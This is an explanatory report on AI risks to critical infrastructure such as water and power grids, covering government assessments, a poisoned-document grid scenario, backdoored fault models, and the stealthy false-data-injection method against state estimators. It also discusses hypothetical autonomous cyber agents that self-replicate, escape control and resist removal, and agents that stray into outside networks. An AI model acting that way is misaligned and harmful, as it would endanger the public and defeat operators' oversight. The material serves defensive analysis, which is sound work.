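# AI Threats to Critical Infrastructure Beyond Hardware: Data, Models, Oversight and Connection Points

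## How AI enters critical infrastructure and what can go wrong

Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power, water, health care and communications, whose disruption would seriously harm public safety or the economy. The US government divides it into 16 sectors, each with at least one lead federal agency, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Artificial intelligence (AI) can endanger these systems when operators and their suppliers install it, because its errors and weaknesses then affect the systems that use it. Outsiders can also use AI to attack these systems, whether or not the systems run any AI themselves.

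### One water utility, from the office to the pump

A water utility's office, for example, uses information technology (IT) for email, billing, payroll and customer accounts. Its treatment works and pumping stations use operational technology (OT), which the US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA (2024), defines as hardware and software that detects or causes a change by directly monitoring or controlling physical devices. A utility may use OT at any stage from the water intake through treatment and storage to the pumps.

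When the water level in a tower drops, a sensor measures the change and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly operates equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The PLC compares the reading with a set value and starts a pump. An operator some miles away follows the process through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software operators use to monitor and control a plant or network. The operator can also change the set value or stop the pump by sending a command through SCADA to the PLC. A database called a historian stores the readings, which office staff may use to plan maintenance.

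According to WaterWorld's trade-press primer *What is operational technology (OT)?*, most water utilities once kept their OT off the internet. Remote monitoring, cloud analytics and connected sensors have since opened paths into it. A failure in OT can stop pumps or overflow a tank, whereas a dead office computer leaves someone without email.

### Where AI comes in

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries issued joint guidance on AI in such plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance describes where AI is used in each layer of the same chain. Predictive models are the usual kind from the sensors up to site-wide supervision. These programs have learned patterns from past measurements and produce forecasts or classifications. Some modern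 PLCs already run small predictive models. Large language models (LLMs), which take in and produce text, are typically used in the office layers and may work on data exported from OT.

Demand forecasting and leak detection are older uses of AI in water systems, according to Water & Wastewater Asia's *Generative AI emerging as catalyst for smarter water management and customer engagement*, which draws on a report by the vendor Xylem. Newer designs add language models. In *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an LLM read descriptions of local events and estimated demand on a five-step scale for the next two, four or six hours. A separate machine-learning model then used the estimates and the network's current state to set pump speeds and valve positions. The system was tested only in simulation, on a network of 97 nodes. The six-hour forecasts cut energy use by 71% and the error in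 water pressure by 37%, compared with a machine-learning controller that had no LLM forecasts.

Fault detection is hard because a strange reading may come from a burst main, a broken gauge or a forged signal. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes a quick screen meant to tell cyberattacks from faults. Its test cases come from a simulation of a model network called C-Town. Each case contains about two days of hourly readings with some random noise, and then either a manipulation of the data or an instrument fault. The analysis uses only readings up to two to six hours after the trouble starts, which is roughly what an operator on shift would have.

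Water Online's *How AI Is Democratizing Utility Intelligence* (2026) describes utility staff using AI assistants to query operational data in plain English, where they once had to wait for an analyst who knew the database language. However, an LLM can produce a plausible but false answer, and CISA lists unsafe operating conditions and equipment damage among the possible results.

An AI agent goes further than an assistant by carrying out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or other software. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026), written for Jordan's leaking water network, connects such agents to SCADA data and a "digital twin", a running simulation of the pipes. How much an agent should control is still an open design question. Wen and colleagues did not let their LLM control the pumps because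 it may issue commands that are physically impossible or outside the operating limits, tends to settle on mediocre solutions, and may answer too slowly. CISA says LLMs "almost certainly should not" be used for safety decisions, and advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop.

Finally, a utility can acquire AI unintentionally, because suppliers now build it into some industrial devices. These devices may need an internet connection to work. CISA therefore tells operators to ask suppliers where a product uses AI, where the model is hosted, what happens to the utility's data, and whether the operator can switch off the AI features.

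Water utilities use little AI in their operations so far. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023) reports that 12 of a random sample of 49 large US utilities had used AI in some form, but none had a fully integrated, continuing application. A small industry survey, WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), found that 2% of utilities use AI at scale. Other sectors may well be further along. For many water utilities, harm from an AI that helps run the plant is mostly a risk for the coming years, although an attacker's AI could harm a utility that uses no AI itself.

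### CISA's three categories of risk

CISA sorted the dangers into three categories in December 2023, and GAO sets them out.

*Attacks using AI* are physical or cyber attacks that someone uses AI to plan, automate, improve or scale up. At the utility, an attacker might pose as the firm that maintains the PLCs and send the night operator a convincing AI-generated request for a password.

*Attacks targeting AI systems* are attacks on the AI that supports the infrastructure. For example, an intruder might feed the fault detector readings that stop it from raising an alarm while a pump overheats.

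*Failures in AI design and implementation* can cause harm without an attacker. The best version of Wen and colleagues' simulated controller used far less energy than the simulator's built-in rules, which held the pressure above the upper limit most of the time. But it broke the lower pressure limit at a rate of 15%, against 3% for the rules. Low pressure matters more than an average score suggests. It can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). A utility that bought such a controller for its energy savings could end up with a less safe network.

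The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, published the categories again in its guidelines of April 2024. CISA led the work, according to its director at the time, Jen Easterly, quoted in Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. By then the last category had grown to cover poor maintenance, statistical bias, and both too much and too little reliance on AI, according to *Security Snippets*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC) adopted the same categories in *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025), but called the last one "reliability of AI".

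The scheme sorts harms by how they begin, but some cases are hard to classify. If an attacker uses AI to corrupt another AI, the case falls under two headings. An agent may also enter another organisation's network while doing a task that nobody intended as an attack. That is presumably a design failure, but the victim may not have installed any AI.

### Four things at risk

Harm can also be classified by what it acts on, most importantly data, model integrity, oversight and connection points. A wave of attacks on American water utilities in July 2026 illustrates several of these. Attackers reached PLCs over the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor or control them. On 30 July, the FBI and EPA said that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure. CISA's alert of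 the same day (2026) adds boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Neither notice attributes any part of the attacks to AI, so the attacks are evidence about the state of the utilities, not about AI's role in attacking them.

Data comes first because everything else at the plant, including the operator's judgement, depends on it. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026), citing a CISA advisory, describes related attacks on PLCs in which intruders altered what SCADA and operator screens displayed and disabled alarm and shutdown logic. The altered screens deceive an operator for a shift, but if the false tank levels also reach the historian and the utility later retrains its demand forecast on them, the error will remain after the intrusion ends. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from or retrieves so that the model behaves wrongly.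 It can also work through feedback. CISC gives the example of attackers who repeatedly mark a model's correct outputs as wrong until it learns the wrong pattern.

Model integrity means that a deployed model is the one its operator approved and has not been secretly altered. In the July attacks, one organisation noticed discrepancies in the logic running at several of its sites and found modified PLC files. For ordinary control programs like these, the FBI and EPA advise operators to compare the running program with a known good copy. An engineer can also read such a program line by line, but an AI model consists of weights, learned numbers that determine what it does, and an engineer can learn very little from reading them. Suppose a supplier's update to the pump-fault model contains a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The model could pass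 every acceptance test and still miss the one fault the attacker wanted it to miss. Comparing the file with the approved copy would reveal a later substitution, but not a backdoor that was already there when the operator approved the model.

Oversight means that people can notice a wrong output, overrule it and run the plant without it. According to CISA, this ability can be lost when false alarms wear operators out or when long reliance on AI erodes their skill at running equipment by hand. That skill mattered in the July attacks, when most of the affected utilities in Minnesota kept operating on manual controls, as WaterWorld reports. A crew that had left pump scheduling to software for ten years might not have managed it. In a 2026 survey by the American Water Works Association (AWWA), 49% of respondents had no policy governing the use of AI.

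Connection points are gateways, suppliers, software registries, cloud services or grid connections that many systems depend on or can be reached through. At the utility, a contractor fitted a cellular modem at a pumping station and never recorded it. CISA warned that attackers were reaching PLCs through such modems even at utilities with mature security, because routine scans may miss the modems. Contractors also repeat network set-ups across clients. The FBI and EPA point to similar set-ups at several victims, which let an attacker reuse what worked at the last one. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) gives CISA's count of more than 100 internet-exposed systems targeted that month. The attacks may not have required much skill. One industry commentator in MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* thought that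 exposed controllers and default passwords may have been enough.

A shared AI service would be the same kind of connection point. If fifty utilities took their demand forecasts from one cloud model, a bad update could disrupt all fifty at once. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several systems fail together because they share a component or supplier.

### Why controls on chips do not settle the matter

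Chip export controls are government limits on selling advanced AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to certain countries or buyers. Hardware controls is a wider term that also covers measures built on the chips themselves, such as verifying their location. Both aim to control who can get computing power and where it runs, but the threats at the water utility mostly have other causes. A lawfully bought chip can run a poisoned model as well as a sound one. The July attackers needed no physical access to change settings over a network, and the controllers they changed contain no advanced AI chips. An attacker who wants to use AI can download an open-weight model, whose weights are available to anyone, and run it on computers they already have. Chip controls may still affect how many capable attackers there are, and how soon, but they don't affect whether a pumping station has an unrecorded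 modem.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Claims about these threats rest on different kinds of evidence, and much confusion comes from using one kind where another is needed. If an AI model completes an attack on a test range, the result shows what the model can do under those conditions. We need intrusion reports to learn whether anyone has tried the same attack on a town's water supply.

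| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Official assessments | Which dangers do governments and expert bodies expect? | How likely each is, unless the assessors estimated it |
| Theory and laboratory experiments | Is a given way of corrupting data or a model possible, and at what effort? | Whether an attacker could get that access at a working utility |
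| Test ranges, which imitate industrial networks | How far can an AI model get against control systems? | How it would fare against alert defenders and an unfamiliar plant |
| Intrusion reports | Have attackers used AI, and for which steps? | Whether they would have succeeded without it |
| Incident disclosures | Have AI agents entered outside systems without permission? | How many cases nobody noticed or published |
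| Outage records | How far does a failure at a shared connection point spread? | Whether AI makes such failures more likely |
| Audits and human studies | Do organisations and people catch AI's errors? | Whether the findings carry over to a control room under pressure |

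## Government risk assessments and expert frameworks

No government can protect every waterworks, hospital and substation against every threat at once, so officials ask analysts which threats to deal with first. To answer, the analysts have to list the threats and estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do.

### From a list of threats to a ranking

US federal guidance, as GAO summarises it, breaks a risk into four factors. A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm, such as an intruder who wants to stop the pumps. A vulnerability is a weakness that the threat can exploit, such as a modem nobody recorded. Likelihood is the probability that the threat can exploit the weakness, and impact is the amount of harm that would follow. Analysts then combine likelihood and impact into a level of risk. The simplest way is to multiply them:

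level of risk = likelihood × impact

If the likelihood is a probability per year and the impact is a sum of money, the result is an average loss per year.

In the earlier example, fifty water utilities share one cloud model for forecasting demand. All the numbers here are invented. In any year, there is a 20% chance that an intruder reaches an exposed controller at one of the utilities and does $2 million of damage. A corrupted update to the shared model would hit all fifty and cost $40 million. Nobody has seen such a case, so the analysts can only estimate its likelihood at between 0.2% and 5% a year.

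| Invented example | Exposed controller | Corrupted shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood per year | 20% | 0.2% to 5% |
| Damage if it happens | $2 million | $40 million |
| Average loss per year | $400,000 | $80,000 to $2 million |

The exposed controller is five times as serious as the corrupted model at the low end of the range, while the corrupted model is five times as serious at the high end. The two are equally serious at a likelihood of 1%, and the analysts cannot tell from their evidence whether the actual likelihood is above or below that.

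The same uncertainty affects the choice of remedies. Suppose that a yearly search for unrecorded modems costs $100,000 and halves the likelihood of the first threat. The search saves $200,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying. Testing every model update before installation also costs $100,000 and halves the likelihood of the second threat. The testing saves between $40,000 and $1 million, depending on the original likelihood, and is worth buying only if that likelihood is above 0.5%. An analyst who matches remedies to threats but leaves out the likelihoods cannot tell whether a remedy is worth its cost.

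Governments often rate risks with scores instead of dollar amounts. For the UK's National Risk Register, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* has departments score the likelihood of a "reasonable worst-case scenario" from 1 to 5. Departments assess floods and accidents over the next five years, using data and modelling, and attacks over the next two, weighing the attackers' intent against their capability. An AI that fails by itself would presumably count as an accident and a poisoned one as an attack, so the two likelihoods would cover different periods and rest on different kinds of evidence.

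### The American assessments

The US government tried to assess AI risk across all its critical infrastructure in the winter of 2023–24. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the lead agencies to assess each sector within 90 days and every year after that. Nine agencies delivered 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for election infrastructure, a subsector of government facilities.

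GAO then audited all 17 assessments. It selected six activities from federal guidance that a sound assessment should include, checked the selection with experts inside and outside GAO, and evaluated each assessment against the six activities.

| Activity | Assessments that fully met it | Assessments that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 (both partly met it) |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | 0 |
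| Identify potential risks, with threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 | 17 (16 partly met it, 1 not at all) |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 17 |
| Identify remedies | 16 | 1 (not at all) |
| Match remedies to risks | 0 | 17 (7 partly met it, 10 not at all) |

The agencies could describe how their sectors were using AI and what might make it safer, but they had far more trouble assessing the risks. Most assessments covered threats, vulnerabilities and impact. Only one gave any likelihoods, and it must have lacked one of the other factors, because GAO marked none of the 17 as complete. Without likelihoods, no agency could work out a level of risk, and GAO gives this as one reason why the remedies were not matched to the risks. One agency wrote that there were several strategies for keeping a network reliable but did not say what they were. Others proposed sensible measures,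 such as backup systems, a switch to shut down a compromised AI, and records of where a model's data came from, but did not say which an operator should choose if it could afford only one.

GAO checked only whether each element was present, not whether the agency had got it right. It also withheld the names of the sectors because the assessments may be sensitive, so the public cannot tell whether the water sector's assessment was among the better ones.

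The agencies explained the gaps by saying that 90 days was too short and that the guidance from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which most of them followed, had not asked them to estimate likelihoods or levels of risk, or to match remedies to risks. CISA officials added that the technology was so new that the sectors had few past cases to learn from. More time and a better template would deal with the first two problems. The third is harder, because a template can't supply the evidence needed to estimate likelihood. CISA's revised template of August 2024 invited percentages or rankings, but GAO judged that it still did not fully cover likelihood.

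An agency that doesn't know a probability can still give an informative range, though a single made-up number may be worse than none. In the invented example, the range shows that it is worth spending significant money to learn more about the shared model, because the answer could reverse the utilities' priorities.

### What happened to the yearly assessments

GAO's only recommendation in December 2024 was that DHS quickly close the gaps in its guidance and share the updated version with all nine agencies. DHS agreed and promised new guidance by 31 March 2025. A second round of assessments was due at the end of January.

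President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (law-firm alert, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO*, 2025), ending its requirement for yearly assessments. In March he ordered a review of federal infrastructure policy. According to DHS, that review paused work under the 2024 presidential memorandum on protecting critical infrastructure, and agencies cannot prepare sector risk assessments of any kind until the review ends.

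GAO still listed its recommendation as open in July 2026, with completion now estimated for 31 March 2027, two years after the original date. Its status entry does not record whether any agency delivered the second round before the pause. The round GAO audited dates from January 2024, so it could not cover AI models released since then.

### Forecasts from British intelligence

Unlike the American assessments, those by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency, attach a standard likelihood term to each judgement. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* gives the percentages each term represents. The table shows these percentages for the main judgements in the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025.

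| NCSC judgement for the period to 2027 | Term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep making parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |
| The growing use of AI in critical infrastructure gives attackers more to attack | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |
| AI tools will give more states and other groups the means to break into systems | Highly likely | About 80% to 90% |
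| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | About 25% to 35% |
| All defenders will have access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |

The NCSC reports that attackers now need only days to exploit a software flaw after it is disclosed, and it expects AI to shorten that time further. This matters most for plants that cannot update their systems quickly. A utility that can stop its pumps for maintenance only once a season will usually be unable to install a fix before attackers can exploit the flaw. The NCSC therefore expects a greater threat to operational technology with weak security. It also expects only the most capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced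 operations, while most other groups adapt commercial or open-source models.

In the table, "unlikely" means a chance of between one in four and about one in three, which is higher than the word may suggest. The "realistic possibility" that critical systems become more vulnerable applies only if defences fail to improve, and the NCSC has given no figure for the case where operators do improve them.

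These figures are the likelihoods of developments, such as the spread of a tool, not levels of risk. The NCSC does not estimate impact, such as how many people would lose water or for how long. The Americans mostly described impact without likelihood, but their findings can't simply be combined with the British likelihoods, because the two cover different events.

The scale is also too coarse for rare disasters. Its lowest term, "remote chance", covers probabilities from just above zero to about 5%. The whole range for the corrupted shared model in the invented example falls within that term, including the 1% mark at which the ranking of the two threats reverses. An analyst could therefore choose the right term and still not establish which threat ranks higher.

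The NCSC has since looked a year further ahead. In a June 2026 lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said it is "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI against known weaknesses in old technology in critical infrastructure. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* and The Record both report that term. RUSI's own summary of the lecture, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, says only "likely", but adds that the attacks would come "at scale". On the British yardstick, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, and "likely" means 55% to 75%. Horne's quoted words are the better guide to the agency's view. One attacker using AI against one old controller would fulfil the forecast as he put it, whereas an attack "at scale" would have to reach many.

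Horne also said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and had linked about three-quarters of them to states. The count covers cyber incidents in general. AI could make such attacks worse, but the count doesn't measure how often it already has.

The NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones. Likewise, the agencies that wrote the American assessments consistently saw it as a way to expand current tactics. In 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, took much the same view, according to *Five Eyes on AIs*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. These views are not independent, because the partners share intelligence and the NCSC is one of the Five Eyes agencies. If the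 agencies are right, though, much of the defence against AI-assisted attackers is work that operators already know they should do, such as replacing default passwords and unsupported equipment.

These assessments could soon be out of date. The NCSC wrote in May 2025 that technical surprise was likely, and the intrusions recorded since then test its forecast about automated attacks better than further argument would.

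### How one bad document could reach the grid

In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) tried to describe what happens inside a control room once something has gone wrong, which forecasts about attackers barely cover. The paper, published in August by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, is a "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey that organises existing research instead of reporting new experiments. Its main example is a company that runs a high-voltage electricity grid.

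The company buys an AI assistant from a vendor to help staff sort incidents, plan maintenance and make operating decisions. The assistant searches engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, vendor notices and internal procedures. An attacker tampers with one of these sources before it reaches the company. Later, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching step. The operator, who has little time, incomplete information and too many alarms, accepts the advice because it seems to follow procedure. The step changes the settings that protect equipment, or the assumptions about which power stations should run, and puts more strain on neighbouring systems. Other software reuses the wrong information. When staff finally suspect the assistant, it is unclear whether the company or the vendor should deal with it.

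A conventional list of attack types would put parts of this story under data poisoning, supply-chain compromise and operator deception. Each label is correct, but none of them explains how a tampered document became a danger to the grid. Thapa and colleagues instead ask five questions about any such case:

- *Capability emergence*: what can attackers, and defenders, now do with AI that they could not do before, or could not do as cheaply? Here AI may have helped the attacker to write a convincing false document.
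- *Infiltration pathways*: how does the corruption get in through data, models or suppliers? Here it came through a source that the assistant consults. Staff who use a public chatbot without permission would open another path.
- *Cross-system propagation*: how does the failure spread? Here it travelled through shared data and through the physical links of the grid.
- *Control authority*: who really decides what happens? The operator had the formal power to refuse the advice, but little time or information with which to use it.
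- *Response capacity*: can the organisation detect the failure, contain it and recover? Here nobody had settled who was responsible for the assistant.

The questions are useful because each leads to a different remedy. The company can verify where documents come from, map which tools depend on the same data, limit what the assistant may do, and rehearse working without it. This is close to matching remedies to risks, which GAO found incomplete or missing in all 17 American assessments.

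The framework also makes it easier to see how research and practice differ. Researchers usually grade a detector by its accuracy on fixed test data. Thapa and colleagues argue that an operator should care more about the time from the first unsafe output to effective containment, which includes checking the alarm, finding someone with the authority to act, and confirming that the action worked. A one-second alarm does little good if staff on shift then need forty minutes to find out who may switch the assistant off.

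To build the framework, the team screened 250 sources, most of them published between 2015 and January 2026, and kept 226. The sources included government reports and some papers that had not been peer-reviewed. For each of the five questions, the team wrote ten narrower ones, coded the sources against all fifty, and merged the results into 21 categories. A source could count under more than one heading. Capability emergence had 157 sources, infiltration pathways 65, control authority 40, response capacity 35 and cross-system propagation 23.

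Thapa and colleagues warn that those counts show how much evidence the public literature contains, not how often anything happens, so they do not rank the dangers. Evidence on propagation is thin because it is hard to observe a failure spreading from one sector to another, and the team thinks such failures may be among the most harmful. The team also chose the five headings before coding the sources, and acknowledges that this may favour material that fits them. The grid example is hypothetical, and the framework does not estimate the likelihood of any step in it or the damage that would result.

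The estimated likelihood of a new kind of threat may span a very wide range, because the uncertainties about each step multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four things must happen in the same year: an attacker corrupts a source, the assistant gives unsafe advice because of it, the operator follows the advice, and the disturbance spreads before anyone contains it. If each step has a probability of between 10% and 50%, given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all four is between 1 in 10,000 (0.1⁴) and 1 in 16 (0.5⁴). The highest estimate is 625 times the lowest, even though the range for each step is only fivefold. The calculation is also oversimplified, since Thapa and colleagues stress that their five dimensions need not follow one another in order and can feed back into each other. Measuring even one step, such as how often operators accept bad advice,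 would help narrow the range.

### A catastrophe with no known probability

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that the possible consequences of these agents are large enough to justify acting before anyone can estimate their likelihood. Dubber and Lazar define a military AI cyber agent as software that plans and carries out cyber operations entirely by itself. They call the risk catastrophic, using the legal scholar Richard Posner's term for an event "of low or unknown probability" that would cause enormous losses if it occurred.

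They argue that AI tools can already do most of the separate stages of a cyber attack with little or no human help. The tools are weakest at the last stage, where the agent must decide by itself what to do inside a complicated network, and work on joining the stages together is also unfinished. They acknowledge that there is no public evidence that anyone has deployed such an agent.

They argue that states might want these weapons for leverage, which is why states already threaten each other's electricity, fuel and water. A smaller state might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership. Rivalry could push states to field these weapons before testing them properly.

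If the owner loses control, a robot weapon eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a software agent could copy itself across many networks and might survive the loss of any one machine. Defenders could not be sure they had removed it until they had found every copy.

Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. The first is that AI agents are too brittle to work without supervision. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because data travels in standard, labelled formats. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya, much simpler self-spreading programs from 2017, caused more than $14 billion of damage. This example shows that harmful code needs no intelligence to spread, but not that an AI agent could keep working towards a goal for months while people tried to remove it, which the catastrophe requires.

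Dubber and Lazar argue that defenders could fail to notice files as large as an AI model, citing several data thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network without timely detection. These cases are good evidence that large transfers can go unseen, but the stolen data only had to leave once. An AI model spread over many machines has to keep exchanging data and using computing power to run. Dubber and Lazar concede that slow connections would limit an agent running this way, but consider this an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years.

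The third objection is that states could ban these weapons. The paper answers that a ban alone would not be enough. It argues that inspectors could hardly verify one, because a state that reveals the software flaws its weapons exploit makes those flaws useless, and that leaked code spreads in a way that nuclear material does not. It still favours limiting proliferation, for instance by not handing such agents to proxy forces.

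Another gap in the feasibility argument is that tools that can each do one stage do not yet amount to an agent that can do them all. If an agent got each of seven stages right 80% of the time (an invented figure), it would complete all seven in only about one attempt in five. An agent that could retry failed steps would do better, and even a one-in-five success rate is a concern if attempts are easy to repeat. The argument does not establish the actual probability of success.

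The NCSC's forecast conflicts with this less than it first appears to, because the two cover different periods. The NCSC put the chance of fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 at 25% to 35% and expected skilled people to stay involved until then, while Dubber and Lazar are looking a few years beyond current technology. The NCSC's percentage is also not an estimate of how likely their catastrophe is, because the catastrophe also requires an agent that copies itself, escapes control and resists removal.

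A government cannot calculate the level of risk from this threat without estimating its likelihood, and the threat could rank first or last depending on the estimate. But a government does not always need a ranking to choose a remedy. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks into segments, keeping manual controls that work when the computers cannot be trusted, and storing critical records offline. They point out that this is old advice that many operators have not followed, often because of the cost.

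Such measures can be worth buying at any likelihood in the range. If the fifty invented utilities spend $200,000 a year on practising manual operation, and this halves the damage from either threat, the practice saves an average of $240,000 a year when the likelihood of a corrupted model is at the bottom of the analysts' range and $1.2 million when it is at the top. Both savings exceed the cost, so the utilities benefit without needing to know which threat is greater.

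## Corrupted data and altered models: theory and laboratory experiments

In the grid accident that Thapa and colleagues imagined, an attacker first tampered with a document the company trusted. Engineers studied how false information could affect a grid long before language models existed. Their best-known result concerns meter readings and can be proved with a few lines of algebra.

### False readings in a power grid

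A grid's control centre receives readings from meters on lines and at substations. Each reading is slightly wrong, and some quantities have no meter at all. Software called a state estimator therefore works out the condition of the grid that best fits all the readings together. In its simplest form it assumes that

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid's state, and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table of numbers, fixed by the layout and electrical properties of the lines, for calculating what each meter should read in any given state. There are more meters than unknowns, so the readings can be checked against each other.

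The estimator picks the state x̂ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, the gap between the actual readings and those expected if x̂ were correct. If the length of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a set threshold, the software warns of bad data.

Suppose two power lines, A and B, supply a town. One meter measures the flow on A, another the flow on B, and a third the total. The two flows are the unknowns, and the third reading should equal their sum. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1.5 megawatts (MW), a threshold of 3 MW gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

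| Invented readings, in MW | Line A | Line B | Total | Estimated flows on A and B | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 31 | 21 | 49 | 30 and 20 | 1.7 |
| Attacker adds 12 to one meter | 43 | 21 | 49 | 38 and 16 | 8.7 |
| Attacker adds 12 to two meters | 43 | 21 | 61 | 42 and 20 | 1.7 |

The single false reading is inconsistent with the other two and sets off the alarm. The pair of false readings are consistent with each other, so the residual is unchanged, but the estimate for line A is 12 MW too high. An attacker could also subtract 12 MW from both readings and hide a real overload.

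Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same trick works on a grid of any size. Let c be the list of errors the attacker wants to put into the estimate, and let the attacker add Hc to the readings. The estimator then returns x̂ + c instead of x̂, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel. If the unaltered readings would have passed the test, the altered ones pass too, however large c is. In the example, c is 12 for line A and 0 for line B, so the entries of Hc are 12, 0 and 12.

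The attacker still has to reach the right meters. Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on five standard test grids, the largest with 1,122 meters and 299 unknowns. When they picked 30% of that grid's meters at random, an undetectable attack was possible in about 60% of trials. An attacker free to choose the meters needed only four, because most meters depend on only a few of the unknowns. Falsifying one particular unknown usually took ten or fewer meters, and falsifying ten unknowns at once took between 55 and 140.

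### How protected meters restore detection

The same algebra shows how to defend the grid. Suppose the utility secures the meter for the total, so that nobody can alter its reading. The attacker can still add 12 MW to the reading for line A and subtract 12 MW from the reading for line B, because the total doesn't change. If the utility also secures the meter on line A, the attacker can no longer falsify either flow without changing the residual.

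*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* gives the general rule that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is both necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. These measurements come from a minimal set of meters whose readings determine every unknown. The town would need to protect two meters, and the largest test grid would need to protect 299, or about 27% of its meters. A utility can also check some of the unknowns independently.

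Small errors can go undetected even when some meters are protected. With the meters for line A and the total secured, an attacker who alters line B's meter could still shift an estimated flow by about 5 MW without crossing the 3 MW threshold, because the test has to tolerate ordinary meter error.

### What the attacker must know

The 2009 proof assumes an attacker who knows H and can change readings before the estimator uses them. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) discussed both requirements in a longer version of the paper. H changes whenever a line goes out of service for maintenance or after a fault, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators may also notice problems that the software doesn't detect.

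The proof also relies on the "DC" model of power flow, a linear approximation that engineers use because it is fast and dependable. The full "AC" equations are nonlinear, so adding Hc no longer cancels exactly. According to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), this helps the operator, because an attacker would need to know the control centre's estimate of the state, which is hard to obtain.

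Xiao and Weng (2026) argue in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that any set of false readings that obeys the AC equations may look normal to a residual test, whether or not the attacker has a detailed model of the grid. They constructed such readings from data and the general form of the equations. However, an attacker who controls only some of the meters must keep the false readings consistent with the genuine ones. Islam, Serpedin and Takiddin (2026) warn in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* that studies that ignore this constraint can overstate what an attacker can do.

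The nonlinear equations therefore make the attack harder, but the residual test is still not a sufficient defence. An operator also needs secured meters or another check that does not depend on the same readings.

### When the standard itself is learned

The residual test compares readings with known physics. A machine-learning model instead learns from past data what normal operation looks like, so false data can change that standard as well as the readings. An attacker can corrupt the model's training data, the documents it retrieves, or the input it receives while running, and each attack requires a different remedy.

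*Poisoned training data* changes the model itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pump-fault detector learns from 1,000 temperature readings of a healthy pump. The readings average 60°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the detector raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, or 66°C. An intruder adds 50 false readings of 75°C to the historian, marked as normal. When the utility retrains the detector, the average rises to 60.7°C and the standard deviation to 3.7°C. The alarm point moves to about 72°C, so a pump running at 70°C no longer sets off the alarm.

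A fixed limit of 68°C, set by an engineer and kept outside the model, would still catch the hot pump. More data would also help. With 10,000 genuine readings, the same 50 false ones would move the alarm point only to about 67°C.

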